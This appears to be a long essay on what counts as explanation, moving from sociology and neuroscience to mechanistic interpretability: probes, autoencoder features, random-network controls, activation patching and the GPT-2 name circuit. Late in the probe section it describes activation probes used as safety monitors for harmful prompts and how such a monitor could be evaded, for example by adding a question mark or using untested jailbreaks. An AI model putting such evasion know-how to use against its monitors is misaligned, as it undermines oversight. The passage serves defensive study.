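The sociologist Duncan Watts suspects that many explanations in terms of desires and beliefs are much weaker than they feel. To explain why a teacher altered pupils' test answers, we imagine being that teacher, with low pay, poor resources and a small risk of getting caught, and the behaviour then makes sense. But Watts argues in *Common sense and sociological explanations* (2014) that making sense of an action is different from finding its cause, and that sociologists routinely confuse the two.

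When we imagine how people will act, we leave out things that matter. In one experiment, shoppers bought more German wine when the shop played German music, but few people would include the music if they imagined choosing a bottle. We also misjudge groups. Watts cites Mark Granovetter's model of a crowd in which each person joins a riot once enough others have joined. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 follows, and eventually all 100 riot. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first person would riot alone. The two crowds are almost identical, but an observer would probably call one violent and the other peaceful.

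Watts's remedy is for researchers to build an explanation from some cases and test whether it predicts a case they did not use. The new case may be in the past, and the prediction may be a probability or a general pattern. Watts considers passing this test necessary but not sufficient for a causal explanation. He therefore does not support Friedman's position, and his test adds a requirement to the mechanism standard without removing any.

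Turco and Zuckerman (2017), in *Verstehen for Sociology*, defend *verstehen*, the attempt to see a situation through people's eyes, arguing that it often leads to better predictions. In one series of experiments, psychologists divided strangers into arbitrary groups, such as those who preferred Klee's paintings and those who preferred Kandinsky's. People favoured their own group, apparently for no reason. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues asked what the situation looked like to the participants. The groups were almost the only thing that everyone knew about everyone else, so it was reasonable to expect others to cooperate along group lines. Yamagishi's team predicted that the favouritism would disappear if people knew their own group but group membership was not common knowledge, and it did.

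Turco and Zuckerman also criticise one of Watts's experiments, in which people downloaded songs by unknown bands. When participants could see what others had downloaded, early leads grew and the hits became unpredictable. In real life, fashions fade, partly because people tire of liking what everyone else likes. The participants were anonymous and had no reason to stand out, so Turco and Zuckerman think the experiment is a poor guide to markets where people can see who likes what.

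Watts replies that he was discussing how to evaluate explanations, and that researchers may come up with them however they like. He also finds a mistaken intuition in his critics' article. They had said that people become more willing to contribute to a public good as others join in, whereas a fashion can become too popular. But the mathematics shows that people also become less willing to contribute to some public goods once enough others have done so.

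Watts seems to have the stronger argument here. Yamagishi's idea came from empathy, but it is convincing because the experiment could have contradicted it. But Watts goes too far when he says that an explanation of a unique event, such as the success of the Beatles, cannot be causal because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. An explanation of one event can have implications for others, as Elster's account of standing ovations did for shows with cheaper tickets, and Watts himself recommends checking such implications. *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (Hofman, Sharma and Watts, 2017) describes predictive accuracy and interpretability as complements rather than substitutes, which is close to what Turco and Zuckerman wanted.

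Nobody can imagine being a neuron, so empathy is less of a danger in interpretability, but readable labels may pose a similar one. A diagram in which a "Dallas" feature leads to a "Texas" feature and then to "Austin" makes immediate sense to anyone who knows US geography, and a reader may accept it for that reason before looking at the evidence.

### Growing an outcome

A simulation appears to avoid these problems because it has to produce the outcome from stated rules. Joshua Epstein, a leading advocate of the method, expressed this requirement as a motto: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." But he also said that generating an outcome is necessary, not sufficient, for explaining it, as quoted in the essay *ABM fundamentalism* (2016).

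Reproducing an outcome in a simulation isn't sufficient to explain it, because different rules can produce the same outcome. Discriminating landlords, for example, could segregate the road in Schelling's model just as households that are choosy about their neighbours do. A successful simulation may therefore be only a how-possibly explanation, one that shows how the outcome could have come about.

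The simulation itself could also become a black box. León Medina (2017), in *Analytical Sociology and Agent-Based Modeling*, warns that the way analytical sociologists define mechanisms encourages modellers to neglect understanding the process that generates the outcome. They might write the rules, run the program and get the right pattern without learning how the rules produced it.

A trained neural network is an extreme case, because anyone who has the weights can reproduce its behaviour exactly by running it, using real parts whose every operation is known. In Epstein's sense they have grown the outcome, but they have explained almost nothing, because they can't say which of the billions of operations mattered or what those operations accomplished. Idealisation matters in interpretability because an explanation has to be selective. Every readable account leaves out nearly all of the computation,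 and whoever offers one has to justify the omissions.

### From brains to neural networks

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about mathematical models. If you wag your index fingers in opposite directions and gradually speed up, they eventually switch to moving in step. A model by Haken, Kelso and Bunz describes the switch with one equation, dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ, where φ is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle and the ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up. The opposed movement, φ = 180°, is stable only while b/a is above ¼. Below that, any small disturbance sends the fingers into step, where φ = 0. The model also correctly predicts that the movement will become more erratic just before the switch.

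David Kaplan and Carl Craver argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011) that the equation doesn't explain the switch. On their account, the variables in an explanatory model must correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the relations between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those things. The equation relates one feature of the movement to another and has no variable for anything in the nervous system. Kaplan and Craver allow models to simplify and leave things out, so their requirement is close to the sociologists'. Supporters of such models answer that the equation predicts what would happen at speeds nobody has tried, which a summary of the data would not do. That makes it a good law of finger movement, but an explanation of the switch has to give the reason the law holds.

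Philosophers have since applied this idea of explanation to AI. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook complain that much research on explainable AI explains a system piecemeal and never shows how it works as a whole. They recommend the strategies that biologists use to discover how an organism's parts work together. Marcin Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) describes the steps of dividing the network into components, finding out what they do, and putting them back together to see how they produce the behaviour.

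Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines a mechanistic explanation as one that is about the network itself, refers to things that exist in it, traces the causal steps from input to output, and is open to refutation. This definition comes close to the sociological standard, although they arrived at it through the philosophy of science. One difference is that it doesn't require an explanation to have beaten any rival.

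Iwan Williams and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), object that setting mechanism against behaviour is misleading. One good reason to agree is that a mechanism is always a mechanism for something, so researchers have to describe the behaviour correctly before they can look for the parts responsible. If they think a program adds when it really looks up stored answers, they will look for a part that carries digits and never find it. Behaviour can also provide evidence about mechanism. Asking the program for 100 + 1, for example, rules out ordinary addition without anyone opening the code.

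### What survives of the demand

Friedman's critics have shown that predicting well does not excuse every false assumption. But rejecting all of them would rule out much of physics, as his defenders have shown. A narrower version of the sociological demand still holds, in which a false assumption disqualifies an explanation if the result depends on it. Whoever makes the assumption must show that the result does not depend on it, either by replacing it with something closer to the truth or by estimating how much difference the error makes, and must state the range of conditions over which they have shown this.

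Elster's exception for extraordinarily accurate theories, such as Newton's law of gravitation, then becomes unnecessary. Newton left the mechanism of gravitation unspecified rather than assuming a false one. His law explains why the planets move as they do without explaining why bodies attract one another.

Prediction remains an important test of an explanation. The most useful predictions concern cases that the researchers did not use to build the explanation, under conditions where rival explanations disagree. A model that forecasts well despite a false assumption is still worth having, and some AI laboratories now judge interpretability largely by its practical usefulness. But users of such a model should say only that it forecasts well, and state the limits within which it does. An explanation of how a program adds may leave out how the program displays the answer, but it should say that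 the program carries digits only if it does.

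## Evidence from observation: probes and feature labels that predict

Researchers can learn a good deal about a neural network by recording its activations and looking for patterns, without changing anything inside it. This evidence is easy to collect and belongs to association, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. Researchers may train a probe, or write a description of a feature and test how well it predicts when the feature is active. The scores are often excellent, but a high score can have several causes unrelated to how the network works.

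### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers collect texts with known labels, run them through the network, and save the activation at one layer for each text. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability: p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)). Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels.

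Researchers then test the probe on texts it was not trained on. Accuracy is the share of these texts that it classifies correctly. Many papers instead report the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

Suppose a chat model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, and researchers want to know where the refusals come from. In their set of 1,000 prompts, it happens that most of the harmful ones are commands and most of the harmless ones are questions.

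| | Ends in a full stop | Ends in a question mark |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and the model refuses | 475 | 25 |
| Harmless, and the model answers | 25 | 475 |

The researchers probe an early layer at the last token of each prompt, which is the punctuation mark. Suppose attention has not yet brought in anything from the rest of the prompt, so the activation there depends only on the mark and is 1 for a full stop and 0 for a question mark. Training gives w ≈ 5.89 and b ≈ −2.94. The probe therefore predicts refusal with probability 95% after a full stop and 5% after a question mark, and it is correct on 950 of the 1,000 prompts.

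The probe predicted the model's refusals from punctuation, which has no effect on them. The model refuses because of words such as "explosive", which later layers pick up from earlier in the prompt. If we replaced every full stop with a question mark, the model would still refuse the same 500 prompts, but the probe would predict no refusals and its accuracy would fall to 50%.

A very similar problem arose at Google DeepMind in 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues were preparing data for probes of harmful intent. They noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, but the harmful ones were all instructions. The team evened out the formatting before continuing.

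### Probes that memorise

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. Given enough examples, a powerful probe could memorise which words are nouns, using the network only to tell the words apart.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check on probes that became standard. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They also created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar is no help with the control task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They called the gap between a probe's accuracy on the two tasks its selectivity.

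| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe with a hidden layer beat the linear one by a tenth of a point, but it learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that individual words are easier to recognise there.

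*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but criticises this control task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best solution is therefore pure memorisation, and the task is not much like natural language. This is a good reason not to treat selectivity as a measure of how much grammar a layer contains. The control task still shows how much a probe can memorise, which was its main purpose.

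Researchers now also design controls for the specific shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might score well just by detecting an activation's position. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, with an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

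### Information that a network does not need

A probe that passes these controls shows that the network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this by training networks on a task for which a chosen property was useless.

The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. Ravichander and colleagues then trained probes to tell past from present tense, where guessing would have scored 50%. The probe was 82.8% accurate for one typical network trained on this version, and 82.9% accurate for the same kind of network trained on an equally large sample of ordinary sentences.

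Much of the information about tense came from the word vectors that the networks started with, which already contained it from training on other text. When the networks started with random vectors, the probes' accuracy fell to about 63%. This was still better than guessing, and again about the same whether or not tense varied in the training sentences.

In an artificial version of the task, a network had to determine whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" at a random place in half the strings, which did not affect the answer. Probes still detected the "c" well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units did the task equally well but retained less information about the "c", so spare capacity may partly explain why networks keep information the task doesn't require.

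These were small networks of a kind developers now rarely use for language. A modern language model has far more capacity and is trained to predict every sort of text, so it probably contains a great deal of information that has no bearing on a given behaviour, such as refusal.

### Descriptions that predict when a feature is active

Researchers choose the property to probe for in advance, but a sparse autoencoder produces tens of thousands of unnamed features, far too many for people to describe by hand. Researchers therefore show a language model the texts on which a feature is most active and ask it for a description, such as "names of cities in Texas".

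Researchers score a feature's description by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other texts. In one method, a language model reads the description and estimates how active the feature will be on each token, and researchers correlate the estimates with the real values. Another method, called fuzzing, takes less compute. It highlights the tokens on which the feature is active in some texts and other tokens in the rest, and the language model has to use the description to identify which texts are highlighted correctly.

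A good score shows that the description predicts when the feature is active, but as Joshi and colleagues point out, it does not confirm what the feature causes. A feature active on the names of Texan cities might help the model answer questions about Texas, or it might have no effect on any answer.

Average scores can also mislead. Smith and colleagues imagine an autoencoder in which most features each respond to one pair of tokens, while a few uninterpretable features account for the rest of the reconstruction. The average score would be excellent because every feature counts equally. They recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

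### Good scores from random networks

If a high score shows that researchers have found something the network learned, the same method should score low on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using the Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They made random versions of each model, for example by replacing every weight with noise of the same average size and spread. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the trained and random models, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and had a language model describe the features and take the fuzzing test.

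In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. In another control, the researchers gave a trained model fresh noise in place of a word's usual vector each time the word appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

The random models probably did well because random weights still turn a given word into much the same list of numbers each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "Texas", and "the word Texas" accurately describes when that feature is active, although the network has learned nothing about Texas.

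Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not reflect. Features from the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range, as expected of more abstract concepts. They stress that autoencoders may well find more in trained networks than in random ones, but they object that the usual scores cannot show it.

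The autoencoder can be partly random too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary trained language models but fixed part of each autoencoder at random values, or kept it close to them. The descriptions of these autoencoders' features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. Single features used as probes scored 0.69, compared with 0.72. In one version, though, each feature's direction could turn up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning.

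The same team's test on artificial data is harder to dismiss, because they knew the true features. They built activations from 3,200 features, some common and some rare, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. All four reproduced the activations fairly well, accounting for about 71% of the variation. But three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common, and the best recovered 43%.

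### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity was related to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and that researchers should routinely compare their findings with those from random networks. Its test applies the same method to B random copies of the network and counts the number k that score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value, which measures how easily a random network could have matched the result, is (k + 1)/(B + 1). With 100 random copies, it is about 0.01 if none matches the trained network and about 0.10 if nine do.

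In one experiment, the researchers probed BERT, an older language model, for whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. Later layers came closer, and 1,000 sentences may have been too few to detect a modest advantage. When the researchers probed for parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

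The random copies did well because much of the information is already in the words. A sentence that contains "terrible" is probably negative, and a random network preserves enough information about the word for a probe to detect it. So the other layers of BERT contain information about parts of speech, but a probe's success there is not evidence that the network computed it.

Some findings pass the test. The researchers probed Pythia's representations of place names for latitude and longitude. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% after the vectors passed through random layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added information about geography.

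### Google DeepMind's comparison

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Smith and colleagues judged sparse autoencoders by whether they helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. They compared a linear probe on the raw activations with probes that could use only one or a few autoencoder features.

They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. The test set included jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) that were absent from the training data, and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for words in a dangerous instruction. The team expected the autoencoder probes to perform better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less able to learn accidental patterns.

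They found the opposite. The linear probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar prompts, with an AUROC above 0.999. Probes on a single feature did much worse, even on the training prompts. Probes on about 20 features could fit the training prompts but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did slightly worse on the autoencoders' reconstructions than on the original activations, so the autoencoders had lost some of the relevant information.

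The comparison was a little unfair to autoencoders, because they had exposed the question-mark problem, and correcting it also helped the linear probe. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could detect such flaws in data about as well. The DeepMind team made autoencoder research a lower priority after these and other disappointing results.

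Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect autoencoder might not have performed best in this experiment, because it tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. They might not, however accurate the concepts are. He added that a linear probe used purely as a classifier is not an interpretability method, because nobody uses the direction it finds to understand the model. Both points seem right. The experiment shows that these autoencoders were poor tools for detecting harmful intent, but it doesn't show whether their features are real. We also learn very little from the probe's near-perfect score about how Gemma handles a harmful request.

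### What a forecast is good for

Probes can forecast what a model is about to do. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) lists studies that predict from activations whether a model will refuse a request or make something up. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, probes can detect whether an intermediate answer is already correct, so that the software can stop the model early. They can also predict the final answer well before it appears in the text. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) predicts the activations of the answer before the model produces its first token. Probes on these predicted activations forecast behaviour better than probes on the prompt's own activations in all four groups compared, although some of the gains were small.

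These forecasts don't show what causes the behaviour. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* also mentions a study in which steering the concepts inside a reasoning model affected its accuracy, which supports a causal claim. A successful forecast doesn't guarantee that steering will work. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which a probe was accurate but steering along its direction did not reliably change the behaviour.

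People can act on a forecast without knowing its cause, as sailors do when they stay in harbour because the barometer is falling. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes have developed from diagnostic tools into safety monitors. Probes need little extra compute because they reuse activations that the model already computes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, and a probe flags 95 of those along with 2% of the harmless ones. Reviewers could then read 293 prompts instead of 10,000 and miss only five harmful ones, without needing to know why the probe works.

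Reviewers would still need to know when the probe stops working. If it relied on punctuation, anyone could evade it by adding a question mark. Testing on unfamiliar jailbreaks, as DeepMind did, gives some protection, but attackers can invent jailbreaks that nobody has tested. Knowing what the probe relies on would help reviewers anticipate them.

Observation can also narrow the search for a mechanism. If a property becomes readable only after a certain layer, that layer is a sensible place to begin experiments. Autoencoders can turn up possibilities nobody had thought to look for. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* credits them with helping to reveal that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. Even *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical demands, because such work is meant to generate hypotheses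 rather than test them.

### Measured against the mechanism standard

The mechanism standard first requires an explanation to name parts that exist. Activations exist, and so does the direction a probe reads, in the sense that anyone can compute it. But researchers can find such directions in random networks too, so finding one is not evidence that the network's computation uses it as a unit. Autoencoder features have the same weakness, because partly random autoencoders score nearly as well as fully trained ones.

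An explanation must also include what each part does, whereas probes and descriptions show only what correlates with an activation. Someone could perfectly predict when a bank clerk is at her desk from when loan applications arrive, without learning whether she approves the loans or just files the applications.

Observation tells us even less about how the parts together produce the outcome. Probing every layer might show that harmful intent becomes readable at layer 12, but not which earlier parts put the information there or whether any later part uses it to produce a refusal.

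Whether the account assumes anything false depends on what researchers claim for it. They can say that a probe predicts refusals on prompts like these without assuming anything about the mechanism. Saying that the model recognises harm at this layer does assume something about the mechanism, and it would have been false of the probe that read punctuation. An explanation of the model's refusals that rested only on that claim would have failed.

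Of the standard's demands, observation best meets the one for evidence against rival accounts. Control tasks can show that a probe did not just memorise its answers, and comparisons with random networks can show that the information was not already available from the words alone. Tests on new data make it less likely that the probe depends on a quirk of one dataset. A finding that passes all these tests is good evidence that training has made the property easy to read at that point in the network. But the network may still not use the property, just as the networks that Ravichander and colleagues trained encoded tense for no purpose. To find out, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the behaviour changes.

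## Evidence from experiment: changing parts of a network

An experiment would have shown the problem with the probe that predicted refusals from punctuation. If researchers had changed the activation it read, the model would still have refused the same prompts.

### Patching, ablation and steering

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates patching with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers run that prompt and save the activation of one component. They then run "The Colosseum is in" and replace the same component's activation with the saved one. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

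Suppose the model gives these scores to the two cities:

| Run | Paris | Rome | Paris minus Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 15 | 8 | +7 |
| Colosseum | 9 | 14 | −5 |
| Colosseum, with one activation from the Eiffel Tower run | 13 | 11 | +2 |

If two words' scores differ by d, the higher-scoring word is e^d times as likely as the other. Before the patch, "Rome" was about 148 times as likely as "Paris". Afterwards, "Paris" was about 7 times as likely as "Rome". The patch moved the difference by 7 of the 12 points that separate the two ordinary runs, or 58%. Other components presumably account for the rest.

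The simplest form of ablation sets a component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value. If the output is usually near 10, later layers may depend on that level, so setting it to zero can disrupt those layers as well as remove information. Many researchers therefore use mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over similar prompts. This removes only the information that varies between those prompts. Resample ablation replaces the output with the one from a single other prompt, which makes it a form of patching.

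In steering, researchers replace an activation h with h + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α sets the strength of the change. If increasing α makes a model more polite, they have found a way to control its politeness. Joshi and colleagues call this a control handle, and warn that the direction may mix several concepts and may not be the only one that works. Steering could also change the behaviour through a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

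### How GPT-2 picks the right name

The most studied circuit in a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, here "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, does this. The model scores the indirect object above the other name in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average lead of 3.56 points.

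Each of the model's 12 attention layers has 12 heads. A head computes how much to read from each earlier position in the text, then copies information from those positions to the current one. Wang and colleagues assigned 26 of the 144 heads to seven groups.

| Group | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came before it |
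| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", read from the first one and record its position |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", read from the word after the first one, which also signals the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | At the last word, pick up that signal and reduce how much the name movers read from "John" |
| Name mover heads | At the last word, read from "Mary" and raise its score |
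| Negative name mover heads | At the last word, lower the score of the name they read from |
| Backup name mover heads | Raise the score of "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The team worked backwards from the output using path patching, which replaces what one head sends directly to a chosen destination and leaves its other effects alone. The replacements came from sentences with three unrelated names, where no name is repeated. Replacing what three heads sent to the output sharply reduced the lead of "Mary", so the team identified these as the name movers. The team then looked for heads that affected where the name movers read from, and found the four S-inhibition heads. They repeated the search from there and found the heads that detect the repeated name.

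They then tested the whole circuit in three ways. To test faithfulness, they mean-ablated every head outside the circuit. The lead of "Mary" stayed within 0.46 of its original 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. However, this test left the MLPs running. When they removed all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task, so the circuit describes only part of the computation.

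A faithful circuit may still leave out parts that the network uses. If a network had two separate circuits that could each do the task alone, either one would pass the faithfulness test. Wang and colleagues therefore tested for completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then comparing how the two behaved. The circuit and the model still behaved alike when the heads were chosen at random or made up a whole group. But when the team searched for the heads whose removal would make the two differ most, they found sets that left them up to 3.09 points apart, almost as much as the entire original lead.

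Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. The team showed that removing any head changed the lead by at least 1% of its original value once certain other heads were also removed. They also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its lead was within 0.1 points of the full model's, closer than the larger circuit's, but the smaller circuit was much easier to prove incomplete. Choosing by faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the less complete circuit.

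The circuit also led to a prediction about new sentences. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the share of sentences in which the model preferred "John" rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When they inserted a third mention of "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit, but the result supports their account over one in which the model picks the less recent name. Researchers still use the task as a test bed, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

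### Parts that take over

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the lead of "Mary" fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and the team labelled the eight most influential "backup name movers". Someone who ran only this experiment might conclude that the name movers hardly matter. The team guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, which trains it to work without them. Makelov and colleagues cite a later study that found similar backup behaviour in large language models.

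Backup parts are one case of a more general problem. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that most interpretability experiments define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. This definition fails when several causes are each enough on their own. If two heads both copy "Mary" and either is enough, removing one changes nothing, so testing heads one at a time would find no cause. Testing pairs would reveal these two, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and nearly half a million sets of three.

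Experiments can also miss the early steps of a mechanism. Mueller uses the philosopher Ned Hall's example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards them, ducks and survives. The hiker survived because they ducked, and ducked because of the boulder, but they would also have survived without the boulder. Likewise, an early part of a network may affect a middle part, and the middle part may affect the answer, even though removing the early part leaves the answer unchanged.

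Mueller found a case of this in Pythia 70M, a small open model that can continue numbered lists. An earlier study's circuit for this ability included a feature for "the next item in a sequence", but nothing that led to it. The study had kept only parts that affected the final answer. Mueller instead looked for parts that affected the feature itself, and found that features for particular numbers fed into features for lists of numbers, which fed into features for increasing sequences. But the search also found features for numbers in citations, which may have had more to do with the sample of text than with counting. Including every such influence would make the diagram unreadable.

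### A score that depends on the test

The 87% for Wang and colleagues' circuit depends partly on how they measured it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes. The score fell when they used resample ablation instead of mean ablation, and rose when they removed connections between heads instead of whole heads. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit gave a median well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured "Mary" more strongly than the whole model did.

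Even the order of the arithmetic affects a circuit's score. Suppose "Mary" leads by 4 points in one sentence and 0.2 in another when the full model runs, and by 3 and 0.6 when the circuit runs alone. Adding the leads first gives 3.6 out of 4.2, or 86%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives (75% + 300%) / 2, or 188%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher scores. They also found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences, a few of which scored tens of thousands of percent.

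Some of this variation arises because the tests measure different things. With zero ablation, a circuit has to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Mean ablation preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Miller and colleagues showed the effect of this choice with tiny transformers compiled from known programs. Three automatic methods had failed to recover the correct circuits fully, but the "correct" circuits assumed zero ablation and the methods used resample ablation. When both used resample ablation, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly. So a faithfulness score can be informative, but only about the task that the ablation defines. The wide variation between individual sentences is a more serious problem, because an account of how the model picks a name should hold for each sentence.

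### Finding a fact and changing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption that the best place to change a fact in a model is where patching shows it is stored. The test used 652 facts correctly completed by GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights.

Hase and colleagues located each fact by causal tracing, a kind of patching. In one example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. Researchers then restore the original activations a few layers at a time, and the layers that make "Seattle" probable again supposedly carry the fact. Hase and colleagues also used ROME, an editing method, to rewrite the weights of one layer so that the model would give a false answer, and measured how well the edit worked.

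The tracing results and editing success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, where ROME's designers had recommended editing, the correlation was −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Edits at layer 6 worked about 99% of the time, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But this also means that edits worked at layers where tracing indicated the fact was not stored, so a successful edit does not show where the fact is stored. Hase and colleagues did find a relationship when they changed the editing task to resemble causal tracing more closely, though the choice of layer still mattered far more.

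### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues offered an explanation for such successes. A patch can produce exactly the expected change in the output through a part of the network that is normally inactive. They showed this in a network that returns its input, x. Its three hidden units hold the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second value plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

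Suppose researchers run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5.

| Run | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, third unit patched | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along an equal mix of the first two units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Both patches change the output to 5. The patch in the last row takes the difference between the runs from the first unit and writes part of it into the second unit, which no ordinary input activates. Researchers who looked only at the output might conclude that the network represents its input in the first two units.

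Makelov and colleagues reported the same thing in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in an MLP layer between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers so that patching it would reverse the model's information about which name came first. The patch removed 46.7% of the lead of "Mary". But patching the entire layer increased the lead by 8%, and removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output reduced the 46.7% to 13.5%. Patching a direction in the residual stream more than reversed the lead on average, even after the same correction. They also showed that such a patch is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the weights, so an edit could work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

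Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They say these effects simply reflect how networks spread information across units. When they applied the correction to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees is the right one, the patched output fell from 5 to 1.8, so a good explanation would have failed the test.

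Their calculation uses the shortened direction that remains after the correction. Makelov and colleagues describe a patch along the line containing that direction, and rescaling the direction accordingly brings the output back to 5. However, the mix of the first two units then passes the test too, so we cannot tell from the small network whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues say that the labels "true" and "illusory" are artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden units would swap the roles of the two directions.

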